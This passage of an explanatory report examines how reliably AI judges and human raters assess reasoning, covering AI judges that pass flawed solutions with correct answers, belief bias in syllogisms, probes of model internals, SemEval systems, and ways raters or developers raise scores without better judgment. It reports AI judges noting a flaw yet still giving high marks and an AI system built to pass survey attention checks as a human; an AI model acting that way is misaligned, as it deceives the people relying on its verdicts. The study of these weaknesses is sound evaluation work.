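
The examples are convincing, but the overall counts are less so. When the researchers labelled 100 pieces of reasoning themselves, Claude Haiku 5.5 agreed with 73% of their first labels and 75% of their second. Its instructions also defined "independent solving" as solving the problem and then glossing over the student's steps, so a model that solved the problem and then read the solution carefully fitted neither category. The researchers had only summaries of the reasoning from most of the closed models. Even full written reasoning may not reflect what led to the verdict, so they also examined the internals of some models.

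### Evidence from inside the models

For this part of the study, Sun and colleagues needed models whose internal workings they could inspect, so they used GPT-oss-20B and three Qwen3 models. The results may not apply to current leading models.

As a model reads, each of its layers computes long lists of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts something about the text from a weighted sum of these numbers. The researchers trained a probe to predict whether a solution's reasoning was good, using good solutions that the model had passed and flawed ones that it had rejected. For GPT-oss-20B, the probe was right about 89% of the time on new examples of these two kinds, but less than half the time on flawed solutions that the model had passed. The researchers conclude that a correct answer can corrupt the model's internal representation of bad reasoning.

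A simpler explanation is that the probe may have learned to predict the model's verdict instead of the quality of the reasoning, because in the training examples the reasoning was good exactly when the model passed the solution. Such a probe would be wrong about flawed solutions that the model went on to pass. The same problem affects a second set of probes, which tracked GPT-oss-20B's activations while it reasoned about these solutions. Their estimated probability that the reasoning was good rose from about 50% to over 80% just before the verdict, as it would if they were predicting the verdict.

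Training a probe on all three groups, including the flawed solutions that the model passed, avoids this problem. But Sun and colleagues report two results for such probes that are hard to reconcile. In the main text, the probe for GPT-oss-20B does little better than chance on the flawed solutions that the model passed. In an appendix, a probe trained on the same three groups detects 84% of solutions with shuffled steps, although the model rejected only 22.8% of them. If both percentages describe similar samples, the probe must have detected at least 79% of the shuffled solutions that the model passed. In that case, the activations contained information about the scrambled order that the model did not use in its verdict.

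In their last experiment, the researchers took flawed solutions that a model had judged correct and added one to the correct final answer. Depending on the model, this changed between 50.5% and 87.3% of the verdicts to "incorrect". They then left the correct answer in the text but replaced the model's activations at that point with those produced by the wrong answer. This changed between 52.2% and 85.6% of the verdicts when they replaced the activations in every layer, and between 14.2% and 47.2% when they did so in a single layer.

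The answer clearly affects these models' verdicts, but it is less clear that a correct answer hides flaws they would otherwise have found, because changing the answer adds a new error that is itself a reason to reject the solution. In one example, GPT-oss-20B first passed an algebra solution made up of empty jargon. After the answer was changed, it rejected the solution because a coefficient was 22 instead of 21, and the quoted reasoning doesn't mention the jargon. The researchers counted this as a strict rejection, the label meant for spotting the original flaw. A better test might be to delete the final answer and ask the model to judge only the remaining steps.

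### Models trained to score each step

Process reward models seem like an obvious remedy, because developers train them to score each step of a solution instead of the final answer. Sun and colleagues tested three. Two give numerical scores, and for these they counted a solution as rejected if any step scored below 0.5. The third writes out its checks, and they counted a solution as rejected if it concluded that the solution was incorrect. They also tested Jev, a model that reads the whole solution and returns a probability for each grade.

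These four models correctly judged 79.3% to 89.8% of the good solutions and 69.5% to 93.8% of the flawed solutions with wrong answers. They caught only 41.6% to 67.8% of the flawed solutions with correct answers. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B caught the most of these, but it also rejected the most good solutions, about one in five. Like the general models, all four caught circular reasoning most often and often missed skipped steps, catching between 18% and 49% of them.

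One of the two reasons the researchers suggest is that a process reward model may give too little weight to earlier lines, so it accepts a step that is correct in itself but does not follow from anything before it.

The other possible reason is the way developers often label the training data. To avoid paying people to mark every step, they have a model continue the solution many times from each step, and score the step by how often the continuations reach the correct answer. Suppose a solution to the bike problem skips from "40 miles left" to "so he travelled 25 miles". A strong model that continues from there will usually finish with 25, so the step gets a high score. A process reward model trained on such labels learns to judge steps partly by their answers, which it was designed not to do. Neither explanation has been tested on these models, and the second would not apply to models trained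 on steps that people were paid to check.

### Which of the flaws are really flaws

Whether a solution with a missing step is bad depends on how much the solver is allowed to leave out, as with the missing premises discussed earlier. A teacher might accept the bike solution from a university student but not from a ten-year-old. The instructions listed "logical leaps" among the faults to penalise, but none of the six worked examples showed a solution with a missing step. This may be why people did so badly on these solutions.

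Shuffled steps are debatable for a different reason. If every line is true and the lines together establish the answer, a logician might call the argument valid but badly presented. However, the instructions included a shuffled solution with a score of 1 out of 3, so a model that gives such solutions full marks has at least failed to follow the instructions.

When a problem is missing a premise, the steps of the solution may still follow from each other, but the solver has made up a starting fact. This flaw is closer to an unsupported premise than to an invalid argument. The researchers' explanation also fits this flaw less well than the others, because a model can't solve the problem and compare answers unless it remembers the original problem or takes the missing fact from the solution.

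The right mark is debatable even for some circular solutions. In one problem, Jeff has 60 vehicles and twice as many cars as trucks. The flawed solution cites a "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" and says he has 20 trucks because 20 is the only whole number that adds up to 60 with its double. GPT 6 Astra gave it full marks, ignoring the jargon and treating the last part as a correct check of the answer. The researchers count this as excusing a flaw, but 20 trucks and 40 cars do make 60, so a human teacher might well give some credit too.

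How much these disputes matter depends on the model. Claude Fable 5 passed about 166 flawed solutions, fewer than the 228 with missing steps, so missing steps could account for all of its failures. GPT-5 passed about 484, so even if it passed every solution with a missing step, it must also have passed at least a third of the other flawed solutions. If solutions with shuffled steps are excluded too, the overall figures no longer prove that GPT-5 missed any undisputed flaw, although the results by type suggest that most models also had trouble with missing premises.

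VAIR also has no solutions that combine good reasoning with a wrong answer, like the earlier train problem with the miscopied distance, so a judge could get a perfect score on that control set by rejecting every wrong answer unread. VAIR therefore measures how often a correct answer makes a judge too generous, but not how often a wrong answer makes it too harsh. Adding such solutions would also require changing the grading instructions, which allow full marks only if the answer is accurate.

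### Engineering solutions that state the wrong rule

A wrong formula is more clearly a flaw than a missing step. In *ENGTRACE*, a set of engineering problems with exact worked solutions, Gull, Safder and colleagues (2026) planted 60 misstated rules in solutions with correct answers. For example, a solver might write that pressure is force multiplied by area, but then divide force by area and get the right number. Four AI judges labelled at most about a third of the planted rules as errors. Programs that checked the numbers found none, because the numbers were right.

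The researchers also had engineering experts mark flawed steps in other models' solutions. When the final answer was correct, an arithmetic checker and an AI judge together found only 36% of the marked steps. The judge, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, was a 2026 model and had the correct worked solution to compare against, so this weakness isn't limited to old models or to judges that cannot solve the problem.

A misstated rule does not show up in the answer, unlike an arithmetic mistake that leads to a wrong number. Gull and colleagues did not report how often the judges caught the same misstated rules when the answer was wrong, so their result shows that judges miss serious errors in solutions with correct answers, but not that the correct answers caused the judges to miss them.

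### Belief bias on syllogisms

With syllogisms, researchers can build all four combinations of validity and conclusion truth and measure the influence of belief directly. Bertolazzi and colleagues did this for ten open models from the Qwen and Gemma families. Their measure of the content effect equals the belief index when the four combinations have equal weight. The table shows the content effect for five of the models, both when they answered immediately and when they reasoned step by step.

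| Model | Belief index, immediate answer | Belief index, step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.42 | 0.15 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.06 | 0.06 |

Reasoning reduced the bias in nine of the ten models, often to almost nothing. A developer who turns reasoning off to save money may therefore get a much more biased judge, and should screen it with the same reasoning setting that will be used in deployment.

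In the 1983 experiments on people, the believability of the conclusion had more effect on judgments of invalid arguments than of valid ones. In nine of these ten models, when they answered immediately, it had more effect on judgments of valid arguments. Qwen2.5-7B accepted every valid argument with a believable conclusion but only 29% of those with unbelievable ones. It accepted 19% of invalid arguments with believable conclusions and 7% of those with unbelievable ones. The prompt did not tell the models to assume that the premises were true, so they may have rejected valid arguments partly because the premises were false.

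A second set of results covers more developers but is harder to interpret. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* tested 14 models on 160 syllogisms and compared their accuracy on congruent and conflict items. Twelve models did better on the congruent items. But the set was far from balanced, with 18 valid believable arguments, 58 valid unbelievable, 20 invalid believable and 64 invalid unbelievable. The paper also counted conclusions with nonsense words as unbelievable. On this set, a model that always answered "invalid" would get 78% of the congruent items and 26% of the conflict items right, so it would appear to have a 52-point bias.

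The largest gap, 46.9 points for Llama 3.2 3B, results mostly from this imbalance. That model accepted only about 16% of valid arguments and 2% of invalid ones, and those rates would have produced a gap of about 43 points even if belief had no influence. Gemma 3 27B accepted most arguments, and its acceptance rates alone would have produced a gap of about −25 points. Its actual gap was −13.7 points, so its answers leaned towards belief relative to that baseline, even though the negative gap seemed to show overcorrection.

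The four strongest models in that group, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, got at least 99% of the syllogisms right, which left little room for bias, and their gaps were below 2 points. None of the models in either study came out in 2026. Gemini 3 Flash also made few mistakes in the SemEval competition, so short syllogisms are probably too easy to show whether belief influences current leading models on harder arguments.

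### Validity and plausibility inside the models

Bertolazzi and colleagues also looked in the models' activations for an explanation of the bias. They took a model's average activations when it answered "valid" and subtracted its average activations when it answered "invalid", which gave a direction from "invalid" to "valid". They calculated a direction from "false" to "true" in the same way, by asking the model whether single statements were true.

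They compared the directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are at right angles. In two Qwen models that they studied closely, the similarity between validity and truth was roughly 0.5 to 0.6. The direction for whether one category is broader than another had a similarity to validity of only 0.10 to 0.13, and the direction for whether a request is harmless had a slightly negative similarity to validity.

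The overlap also affected the models' answers. While a model judged an argument, the researchers shifted its activations along the truth direction, always against its original verdict. Nine of the ten models had at least one layer where using one task's direction on the other task reversed more than three-quarters of the answers. Models and prompts with more similar directions also tended to show more belief bias.

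"Valid" and "true" both express approval of what the model has read, so some of the overlap might reflect approval in general. The result for "harmless", another approving word, is evidence against this but is not conclusive. The overlap also does not fully explain the bias, because step-by-step reasoning greatly reduced the bias while the directions stayed about as similar as before.

Bertolazzi and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that the models learned to mix up the two ideas from their training text, where most valid arguments also have true premises. They showed that another adjustment to the activations could reduce the belief index of Qwen2.5-32B from 0.35 to 0.07 without making the model less accurate. They picked the layer that gave the best results, so the improvement may be smaller on new arguments. A developer who rents a closed model also can't adjust its activations.

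### Scores that follow a model's trained beliefs

AI judges also give higher marks to claims they agree with when the task isn't about logic. In *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, Zahraei, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models to rate the persuasiveness of arguments from 1 to 7. One model gave "Drinking bleach can cure COVID-19" a 1 and "Drinking bleach cannot cure COVID-19" a 6. Neither sentence offers any evidence, and human raters gave both a 1. Across models and types of claim, agreement alone raised ratings by up to 3.4 points. Telling the models to judge the rhetoric whether or not they agreed did not remove the bias, and sometimes made it worse.

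The models' written explanations often mentioned the weakness. The researchers examined failures in which a one-sentence claim without evidence scored at least 5. In 88% of these failures, the explanation mentioned the missing evidence but the model still gave a high score, for example because the claim was "generally accepted". In most of the others, the explanation credited the claim with support from unnamed studies or experts. Similarly, DeepSeek R1's explanation for the bike problem mentioned the missing 15 miles but excused the omission.

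A high score for a true claim could mean that the judge is good at recognising truth. To separate belief from truth, Zahraei and colleagues trained a small model, OLMo 3 7B, on documents about an invented person, Dr. Soriel Anvik. There are no facts about him for a model to be right about, so any changes in its scores must come from the training. After the model trained on 1,002 documents praising him, its score for "Soriel Anvik is smart" rose from 1 to 6, and its scores for some strong arguments against him fell from 7 to 1. Training on critical documents had the opposite effect. These were extreme cases, and the average shifts were between about 1 and 1.7 points.

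The researchers also tracked the bias during the training of another model, Tulu 3. On claims related to misinformation, the gap between true and false versions grew from 2.44 to 3.29 points after direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses. Later training hardly changed it. Evaluators usually choose which response is better, so if they reward conclusions they agree with, a judge trained on their choices may learn to do the same. However, this experiment did not trace the bias back to the evaluators.

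In other tests, models marked well-written essays with the same structure differently depending on the conclusion. For essays about harmful stereotypes, the difference was 3.40 points for Gemma 2 9B, 2.76 for GPT-4o mini and 0.24 for Llama 3.1 8B. Such large variation is a good reason to test each judge separately. Asking for explicit reasoning usually reduced the bias on syllogisms, but increased it in 40% of the conditions in the essay tests. Perhaps reasoning helps more when the task has a definite method, such as looking for a counterexample.

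A plain statement of something everyone believes can be persuasive in a sense without being a valid argument. The bias on essays is harder to explain this way. Most of the models were small or old, and none was a current flagship, so the size of the effect in today's leading judges is unknown.

### When the reasoning changes the verdict on the answer

An argument can also affect how a judge rates its conclusion. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, asked AI judges whether answers to factual questions were correct, first without and then with the reasoning that had produced them. Another model, Qwen3-8B, wrote the answers and got only 23.2% of one set of questions right.

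| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, without and with reasoning | Correct answers rejected, without and with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% → 86% | 16% → 4% |
| GPT-4o | 30% → 29% | 11% → 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% → 23% | 9% → 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% → 8% | 9% → 44% |

Qwen3-8B accepted most wrong answers once it had read fluent reasoning for them. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest judge in the experiment, became much better at rejecting wrong answers, but it also rejected almost half of the correct ones. Its overall accuracy still rose from 75.8% to 84.0% because most of the answers were wrong. If most had been right, the same changes would have lowered its accuracy.

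On easy school mathematics, where 94% of the answers were correct, Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 75.2% to 94.6% with the reasoning. This gain may not reflect better judgment, because the model was now accepting 99% of all answers, and a judge that accepted everything would have scored 94%.

Tu and colleagues then altered the reasoning while leaving the answers unchanged. When they inserted true but irrelevant facts, nearly all the judges became more likely to call an answer wrong, and false statements had a stronger effect. When a more capable model, DeepSeek-V3.1, wrote both the answers and the reasoning, every judge accepted more wrong answers after reading the reasoning. A developer who shows a judge the full reasoning should therefore test the judge on arguments from writers at least as skilled as those it will grade.

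## Gaming the items and overcorrecting for them

A rater who wants the job, or a developer who wants a good result, can raise a score without improving the judgment it is meant to measure. The rater can answer against their beliefs about the conclusion, learn to recognise a few argument patterns, remember items they or a friend have seen, or let someone or something else answer. AI judges' scores can rise in similar ways, mostly through training.

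### Answering against belief

A rater who has heard that the test is full of traps may distrust every argument with a believable conclusion. Suppose such a rater judges 20 arguments from each combination and answers "valid" this often:

| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 11 of 20 (55%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |
| Invalid | 2 of 20 (10%) | 9 of 20 (45%) |

The rater is right about 36 of the 40 conflict items (90%) but only 22 of the 40 congruent ones (55%). A test with only conflict items would rank this rater near the top. On a crossed set, their accuracy is 72.5%, and the belief index of −0.35 shows that they are overcorrecting.

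People can overcorrect in good faith. *Flexible Correction Processes in Social Judgment* (Wegener and Petty, 1995) argues that people who suspect a bias move their judgment in the opposite direction, by as much as they think the bias has shifted it. If they overestimate the bias, or if there was none, they create a new one. The paper did not study judgments of validity, so it is only a guess that raters would react this way to a warning about belief bias, but it seems plausible because raters can't directly observe how much their beliefs have influenced them.

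Overcorrection does more damage in ordinary work than on a crossed test, because good arguments for true conclusions are so common there. The 237 physics solutions from the first section give a rough idea. Compare the overcorrecting rater with a mirror image, who treats believable conclusions as the first rater treats unbelievable ones, and vice versa. If both raters kept their test habits and could tell right answers from wrong ones, they would do this:

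| | Overcorrecting rater | Mirror image |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the crossed test | 72.5% | 72.5% |
| Error-free solutions accepted, out of 130 | 72 | 117 |
| Flawed solutions with right answers accepted, out of 24 | 2 | 11 |
| Solutions with wrong answers accepted, out of 83 | 37 | 8 |
| Accuracy on all 237 solutions | 59% | 86% |

The overcorrecting rater catches nearly all of the flawed solutions with right answers, but also rejects 58 good solutions and accepts 37 wrong answers. Using its verdicts as a reward would often penalize a model for reasoning well. A rater with an equally strong bias toward conclusions it believes does better, because belief is useful evidence in this sample. A developer might therefore set a stricter limit on negative belief indices than on positive ones. The case for this is weaker for questions that nobody can answer yet, because belief is then a poorer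 guide.

### Recognising a few argument patterns

*The stability of syllogistic reasoning performance over time* (Dames, Klauer and Ragni, 2021) describes a shortcut that some people discover for themselves. Under this "two-some rule", nothing follows if both premises contain the word "some".

Syllogisms have 64 possible pairs of premises, and 37 of them lead to no conclusion. The two-some rule is correct and identifies 16 of those 37. A second rule, that nothing follows from two negative premises, identifies another 12. Someone who knew only these two rules, and assumed that every other pair led to a conclusion, would classify 55 of the 64 pairs correctly, or 86%.

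Logic textbooks teach the same rules, so calling this cheating would be harsh. But a rater can apply them by looking for "some", "no" and "not", without thinking about what the premises mean. Other shortcuts work only within one test. In the whale arguments, for example, both premises ended in the same words only if the argument was invalid.

A rater who relies on such rules will be nearly perfect on some patterns and close to guessing on others. The belief index may be near zero because the rules don't depend on content. A developer can detect the habit by adding patterns that the rules don't cover or by putting the same reasoning into ordinary prose. If accuracy drops sharply, the rater has probably learned the format.

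### Remembering and sharing items

Someone who has seen the items before will answer them quickly and accurately, whatever the pattern or the conclusion, so their results look like those of an excellent reasoner. The developer can tell the two apart by mixing old items with new ones of the same difficulty. A good reasoner would do about equally well on both. Suppose a candidate gets 38 of 40 old items right (95%) but only 28 of 40 new ones (70%). The difference is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

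A matched set of four gives some protection, because remembering that "the whales and mammals one is valid" doesn't help when the same conclusion also appears in an invalid argument. The developer can also reverse a premise in a leaked item. Changing "all sea creatures are mammals" to "all mammals are sea creatures" makes the valid whale argument invalid with the same words. A person who recognises the item without rereading it will give the old answer, and may score well below 50% on a batch of reversed items.

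Mistakes in an answer key can also reveal copying. Kartáč and colleagues examined the 21 errors that their system made on 500 of the public SemEval syllogisms, and concluded that the label was wrong in 10 of them. One syllogism had the premises that all animals are flightless and that all birds are animals. The conclusion that all birds are flightless follows, but the argument was labelled invalid. An evaluator that reasons well should reject such a label, so agreeing with it suggests that the evaluator has memorised the key. A developer who finds mistakes like this in a leaked set could keep a few as unscored checks.

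### Getting outside help

A human candidate can give the questions to an AI model. Current models make few mistakes on short syllogisms, so the answers will probably have a high validity index and a belief index near zero, which is the result the developer hopes to see.

Two studies from 2025 suggest that this is a practical concern. In a survey by Zhang, Xu and Alvero, *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, 34% of participants from an online research platform said they had used language models to help answer open-ended survey questions. The rate may differ for multiple-choice logic items, and some participants may not have admitted their use. Westwood, in *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research*, built an AI system that answered surveys on its own and passed 99.8% of standard attention checks, so passing these checks no longer shows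 that a respondent is human.

For important roles, the developer can supervise part of the test or ask candidates to explain a few answers in a short conversation. A candidate who scored 95% at home and 60% under supervision should be reviewed further, though nerves could explain some of the gap. The rules on AI use should also be clear. If raters may use AI in their normal work, it makes sense to let them use it on the test, but the developer is then measuring a person and a model together, and may be paying for a second copy of an AI judge it already has.

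### What practice changes

Retaking a test can raise a score even if the candidate has learned none of the answers. Dames and colleagues gave 100 German-speaking adults all 64 pairs of premises, then gave them the same pairs again a week later with different wording. For each pair, participants wrote down a conclusion or said that nothing followed, and they received no feedback.

| | First session | Second session |
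|---|---|---|
| Pairs with a valid conclusion | 62.9% | 71.1% |
| Pairs with no valid conclusion | 42.3% | 44.1% |

These percentages come from the researchers' statistical model. The raw averages rose less, from 55.5% to 60.3% on the first kind of pair and from 46.1% to 47.2% on the second. Only the improvement on pairs with a valid conclusion was statistically significant. That improvement happened during the first session, and a week later people had kept it but had not improved further.

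This might reflect better reasoning or a greater willingness to offer a conclusion. Two changes in the second session suggest greater willingness. People were less likely to say that nothing followed when something did, and they more often answered "some … are not …", which was right for some pairs and wrong for others. But willingness alone should have lowered accuracy on the pairs with no valid conclusion, and on average accuracy on those pairs did not fall. Intelligence also seems to have mattered, since only people who scored high on the Raven test, a measure of abstract reasoning, improved on those pairs.

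The premises were about lawyers, boxers, guitarists and similar people, so the study doesn't show whether practice reduces belief bias. Still, if gains of this size carried over to judgments of validity, they would raise the validity index by about 0.10. A candidate who first scored 0.45 could then pass a limit of 0.50 on a second attempt through practice alone. Giving every candidate a practice session first should remove most of this advantage, since Dames and colleagues found that performance levelled off after one session.

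It is safer not to tell people which practice answers were right. Dames and colleagues report that feedback in an earlier experiment seemed to make people aware of how often "nothing follows" was the correct answer. Knowing that proportion would not help anyone judge an argument outside the test.

### What instructions and training change

Simple instructions seem to have limited effects. The third of the 1983 experiments stressed the logical rule more strongly than the second, but the validity index barely changed, from about 0.35 to 0.36, and the belief index rose from 0.39 to 0.50. This comparison is rough, and different students took part in each experiment, so the instructions may not have caused the rise.

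In *Debiasing by instruction* (1994), Evans, Newstead, Allen and Pollard found that explaining at length that a conclusion must follow necessarily from the premises reduced belief bias but did not eliminate it. A smaller belief effect is not enough to show better reasoning, because someone who took "necessarily" as a reason to reject nearly everything would also have a belief index near zero. A developer should therefore check that people given such instructions still accept most valid arguments, including those with believable conclusions.

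Short training has worked well on other problems. In *From bias to sound intuiting*, Boissin, Caparos and colleagues (2021) used the bat-and-ball problem. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. After a brief explanation, many people who had got it wrong could solve similar problems, even when they had to answer quickly. A greater readiness to say "valid" can't explain this, because the answer is a number. But people may have learned a method for one type of problem, much like the two-some rule.

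Members of the same group then tried to train people on syllogisms. *No easy fix for belief bias during syllogistic reasoning?* (Boissin, Caparos and De Neys, 2023) reports more modest results. Training on syllogisms also carries a risk that training on the bat-and-ball problem does not, because a trainee who learns that believable conclusions can mislead may simply start to reject them. Accuracy on conflict items would then rise even if the trainee reasoned no better, while accuracy on congruent items would fall. A developer who trains raters should therefore test them on all four combinations before and after.

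### Training AI judges on public items

Developers in the SemEval competition knew the format and had time to prepare. The organizers published 960 English syllogisms labeled for both validity and plausibility, and announced that the English test would contain the same types. At least nine teams scored a perfect 100 on that test, according to the leaderboard in the paper by Muhamad and colleagues.

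*HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* is the clearest example of training for the format. For the English test, the team fine-tuned a small language model on 23,524 examples, most of them generated by a program that covered all 256 syllogism patterns. They also penalized the model during training for being more confident on some of the four combinations of validity and conclusion truth than on others, which trained it to reduce the bias measure itself.

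The penalty was unnecessary in English, because a version trained without it also got every item right. It seemed to help a good deal on the multilingual test, where accuracy rose from 91.15% to 98.96% and the content effect, the competition's measure of bias, fell from 8.29 to 1.04. On English items with irrelevant premises, adding the penalty alone increased the content effect from 2.13 to 3.19, but that meant only about three mistakes instead of two.

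Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a larger model on syllogisms that used abstract placeholders instead of the names of real things. Abi Akl, Gandon and colleagues (2026), in *SEF-CLGC at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, trained models with under a billion parameters on the public items, in English and in several logical notations. Their best models were about 90% to 93% accurate and tended to accept invalid arguments, especially plausible ones.

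The test contained new arguments, so a perfect score after such training can't simply be dismissed as memorisation. Syllogisms have only 256 patterns, of which 24 are valid, and a model that has learned them all has mastered the subject. But a developer who wants an AI judge needs it to grade other things. The HABIB_TAZ model can only classify arguments and pick out relevant premises, and even within its subject, the team's official accuracy fell to 89.06% on multilingual items with irrelevant premises. A developer could measure how far training carries over by leaving some patterns out of the training data and testing the model on those.

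### Translating syllogisms into logic

Other teams had a language model translate each argument into logical form, then used a conventional program to decide whether it was valid. In the system by Muhamad and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash replaces the argument's terms with letters, as in "All A are B", and a program looks up the pattern in a table of the 24 valid ones. *YNJTC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (Fu, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system. Kartáč and colleagues used a theorem prover, a program that works out whether one formula follows from others. Akinfaderin and Diallo had five combinations of models and prompts vote, and used a solver to decide when the vote was three to two.

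| System | Method | Accuracy | Content effect | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *HABIB_TAZ* | Training on generated syllogisms | 100% | 0 | 100 |
| Muhamad and colleagues | Translation and lookup table | 100% | 0 | 100 |
| Fu and colleagues | Translation and lookup table | 100% | 0 | 100 |
| Li and colleagues | Training with placeholders | 96.34% | 2.15 | 44.86 |
| Kartáč and colleagues | Translation and theorem prover | 95.29% | 3.21 | 39.08 |
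| Akinfaderin and Diallo | Vote, with a solver for close calls | 94.3% | 2.85 | 41.88 |
| Abi Akl and colleagues | Training on English and logic | 90.57% | 8.55 | 27.80 |

These results are for English. Akinfaderin and Diallo measured theirs on public items separate from those used to choose the models. The other results come from the official test.

Translation is arguably a legitimate method. An argument's validity depends on its form, and logic teachers replace "whales" with a letter to help students see that form. The organisers said that any solution was welcome and listed methods of this kind among the existing approaches. Translation can also help a lot. On the 500 public items, adding the prover raised the accuracy of Kartáč and colleagues' small model from 84.17% to 95.83% and reduced its content effect from 14.67 to 2.28.

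Much of this improvement came from the prover. When the same model judged its own formulas without the prover, accuracy was only 79.22% and the content effect rose to 20.21. The formulas still contained words such as "bird" and "animal", which may be why belief could influence the verdict.

The objection is that a perfect score for the whole system reveals little about how the language model judges arguments, because the model only translates them. Belief can also affect translation. In an example from the paper by Muhamad and colleagues, the premise that some housecats enjoy chasing mice seems to become a statement that all felines are animals. This may just be an error in the write-up, since the system made no mistakes on the English test. But it is the kind of mistake to watch for, because the translation replaces what the argument states with a familiar fact.

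The method also depends heavily on format. The program in Muhamad and colleagues' system returns "invalid" if an argument doesn't have exactly three sentences in one of four standard forms. It would therefore reject all four of the earlier "if" arguments about whales having gills, and score 50%, unless the language model first rewrote them as syllogisms. Translation can cause similar failures. French uses "chien" for both "dog" and "canine", which left one valid argument with two terms instead of three. The program rejected it until the team had the model translate into English first.

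Even a perfect score can depend on accepting a doubtful answer key. One test item says that no bikes are cars and every bike is a vehicle, and concludes that some vehicles are bikes. The key marks this invalid, and Muhamad and colleagues cite Gemini's answer of "valid" as an example of belief bias. But if bikes exist, the conclusion follows from the second premise alone, and their lookup table relies on that kind of assumption for other patterns. Kartáč and colleagues found an argument about birds with the same structure and attributed the disagreement to the rules of traditional syllogisms, which require each term to appear in a particular place. Gemini may have reasoned correctly and been marked wrong because it did not apply that convention.

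Translation into logic is best seen as a sound method with a narrow use. If a developer's AI judge will use the translator and the prover to grade real work, testing it with both gives a score that applies to the judge in use. If the developer plans to grade essays with the language model alone, the developer should test the model alone too.

### Gains in the score without gains in judgment

In the earlier example, four evenly spread mistakes beat a single one, and something similar happened on the English leaderboard. One team made four mistakes and scored 95.81, while two teams made one mistake each and scored 57.68. Nothing suggests that anyone made mistakes on purpose.

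A model can also have a low content effect and still judge poorly. One of Abi Akl and colleagues' models had a content effect of 5.89, lower than coin tosses would produce on average, but was only 59.16% accurate. Another was 66.49% accurate and scored 26.54, just below the 27.74 of a model that was 93.19% accurate.

Akinfaderin and Diallo's results show why it helps to separate skill from readiness to say "valid". The two researchers suggest that their solver improved the score by correcting errors caused by belief, but the acceptance rates point to a different explanation.

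| | Models only | With the solver |
|---|---|---|
| Valid arguments accepted | 96.0% | 94.7% |
| Invalid arguments accepted | 9.0% | 6.0% |
| Sensitivity | 3.09 | 3.17 |
| Criterion | −0.20 | −0.03 |
| Belief index | 0.008 | 0.004 |

The belief index was already close to zero, so there was almost no overall belief bias for the solver to remove. Sensitivity barely changed. Mainly, the system became a little less likely to answer "valid", which shows up in the content effect as a reduction in bias.

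### Warning an AI judge about trick questions

A developer might try to reduce belief bias by telling the AI judge to expect bad arguments for believable conclusions. Akinfaderin and Diallo came closest to testing this. One of their prompts included worked examples with step-by-step reasoning, and one of those examples named the content bias. Llama 4 Maverick's content effect was 10.11 with this prompt and 3.83 with a prompt whose worked examples had no reasoning steps.

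It is unclear whether the warning was responsible, because the prompts also differed in the reasoning they showed. Chance may also have contributed. On the 200 items used to compare prompts, an unbiased model of similar accuracy would have a content effect of about 5 or 6 by chance, and this result came from one of 12 combinations of model and prompt. Li and colleagues list prompting among the methods that did not help them, which is another reason not to expect much from a warning.

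The content effect is unsigned, so it also can't show whether Maverick favored believable conclusions or overcorrected against them. The developer should run the same crossed set with and without the warning and compare the signed indices. If the index turns negative with the warning, a milder instruction, such as asking the judge to describe a possible counterexample, may be safer because it gives the judge a task other than doubting the conclusion.

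### Which defences are worth the cost

A crossed set with a signed belief index is the easiest and best defence against people who answer against belief. The design doesn't need to be secret, because a candidate who knows that all four combinations of validity and truth appear equally often still can't tell from a conclusion whether its argument is valid. But it doesn't stop candidates from memorising items or getting help, either of which can produce an excellent index.

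Fresh items keep candidates from answering from memory. Templates make them easy to produce, although people still need to rate the new conclusions. It is sensible to build a large bank of rated conclusions at the start, draw a different selection for each candidate, and retire items that suddenly become easier. Fresh items do little to prevent candidates from using outside help, because a model can answer new syllogisms as easily as old ones.

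Mixing formats, such as syllogisms, arguments with "if", short prose and worked solutions, makes it harder to rely on shortcuts or on tools that handle only syllogisms. However, it makes the results for each format less precise. If 80 items are divided equally among four formats, each format has five items per combination of validity and conclusion truth, and the standard error of the belief index within a format is about twice that of the whole test. With most human raters, the developer can therefore look only for a large drop in accuracy from one format to another. An AI judge can answer enough items for the developer to calculate a separate index for each format.

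Checks hidden in ordinary work are probably the best defence against outside help on the entrance test, because a rater who needed help to pass would need it every day to keep up. They also reduce the temptation to overcorrect, because the rater doesn't know which items are tests. Arguments that whales are fish would stand out, so the hidden items should resemble the real work, such as a maths solution in which two errors cancel out. Raters should know in advance that some of their tasks will be checks.

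Such checks are slow. If a rater judges 200 pieces of work a week and one in 20 is a check, it takes eight weeks to collect 80 answers. The checks must also include good solutions with right answers and, where the task allows, good reasoning that leads to a wrong answer. If every check is a flawed solution with a right answer, raters who notice the pattern will learn to overcorrect by distrusting right answers.

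## What the scores predict

A developer who screens evaluators with a crossed set wants to know whether the scores predict more than skill at judging syllogisms. There is fairly good evidence that the scores agree with other reasoning tests. The evidence that they predict how well someone judges realistic arguments is thin and mostly indirect. No published study appears to have tested whether hiring the top scorers improves labels or oversight, and no published programme appears to hire this way, though companies that recruit raters may have unpublished results.

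### Agreement with other reasoning tests

Erceg, Galić and Ružojčić (2020), in *A reflection on cognitive reflection*, gave 506 students in Zagreb four syllogisms and several other tests. Each syllogism had a believable conclusion that didn't follow from its premises. One was "All flowers have petals. Roses have petals. So roses are flowers." Students got a point for each syllogism they rejected.

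| Other test | Correlation with syllogism score |
|---|---|
| Cognitive Reflection Test (ten questions with tempting wrong answers) | 0.55 |
| Numeracy (four probability questions) | 0.42 |
| Verbal reasoning | 0.33 |
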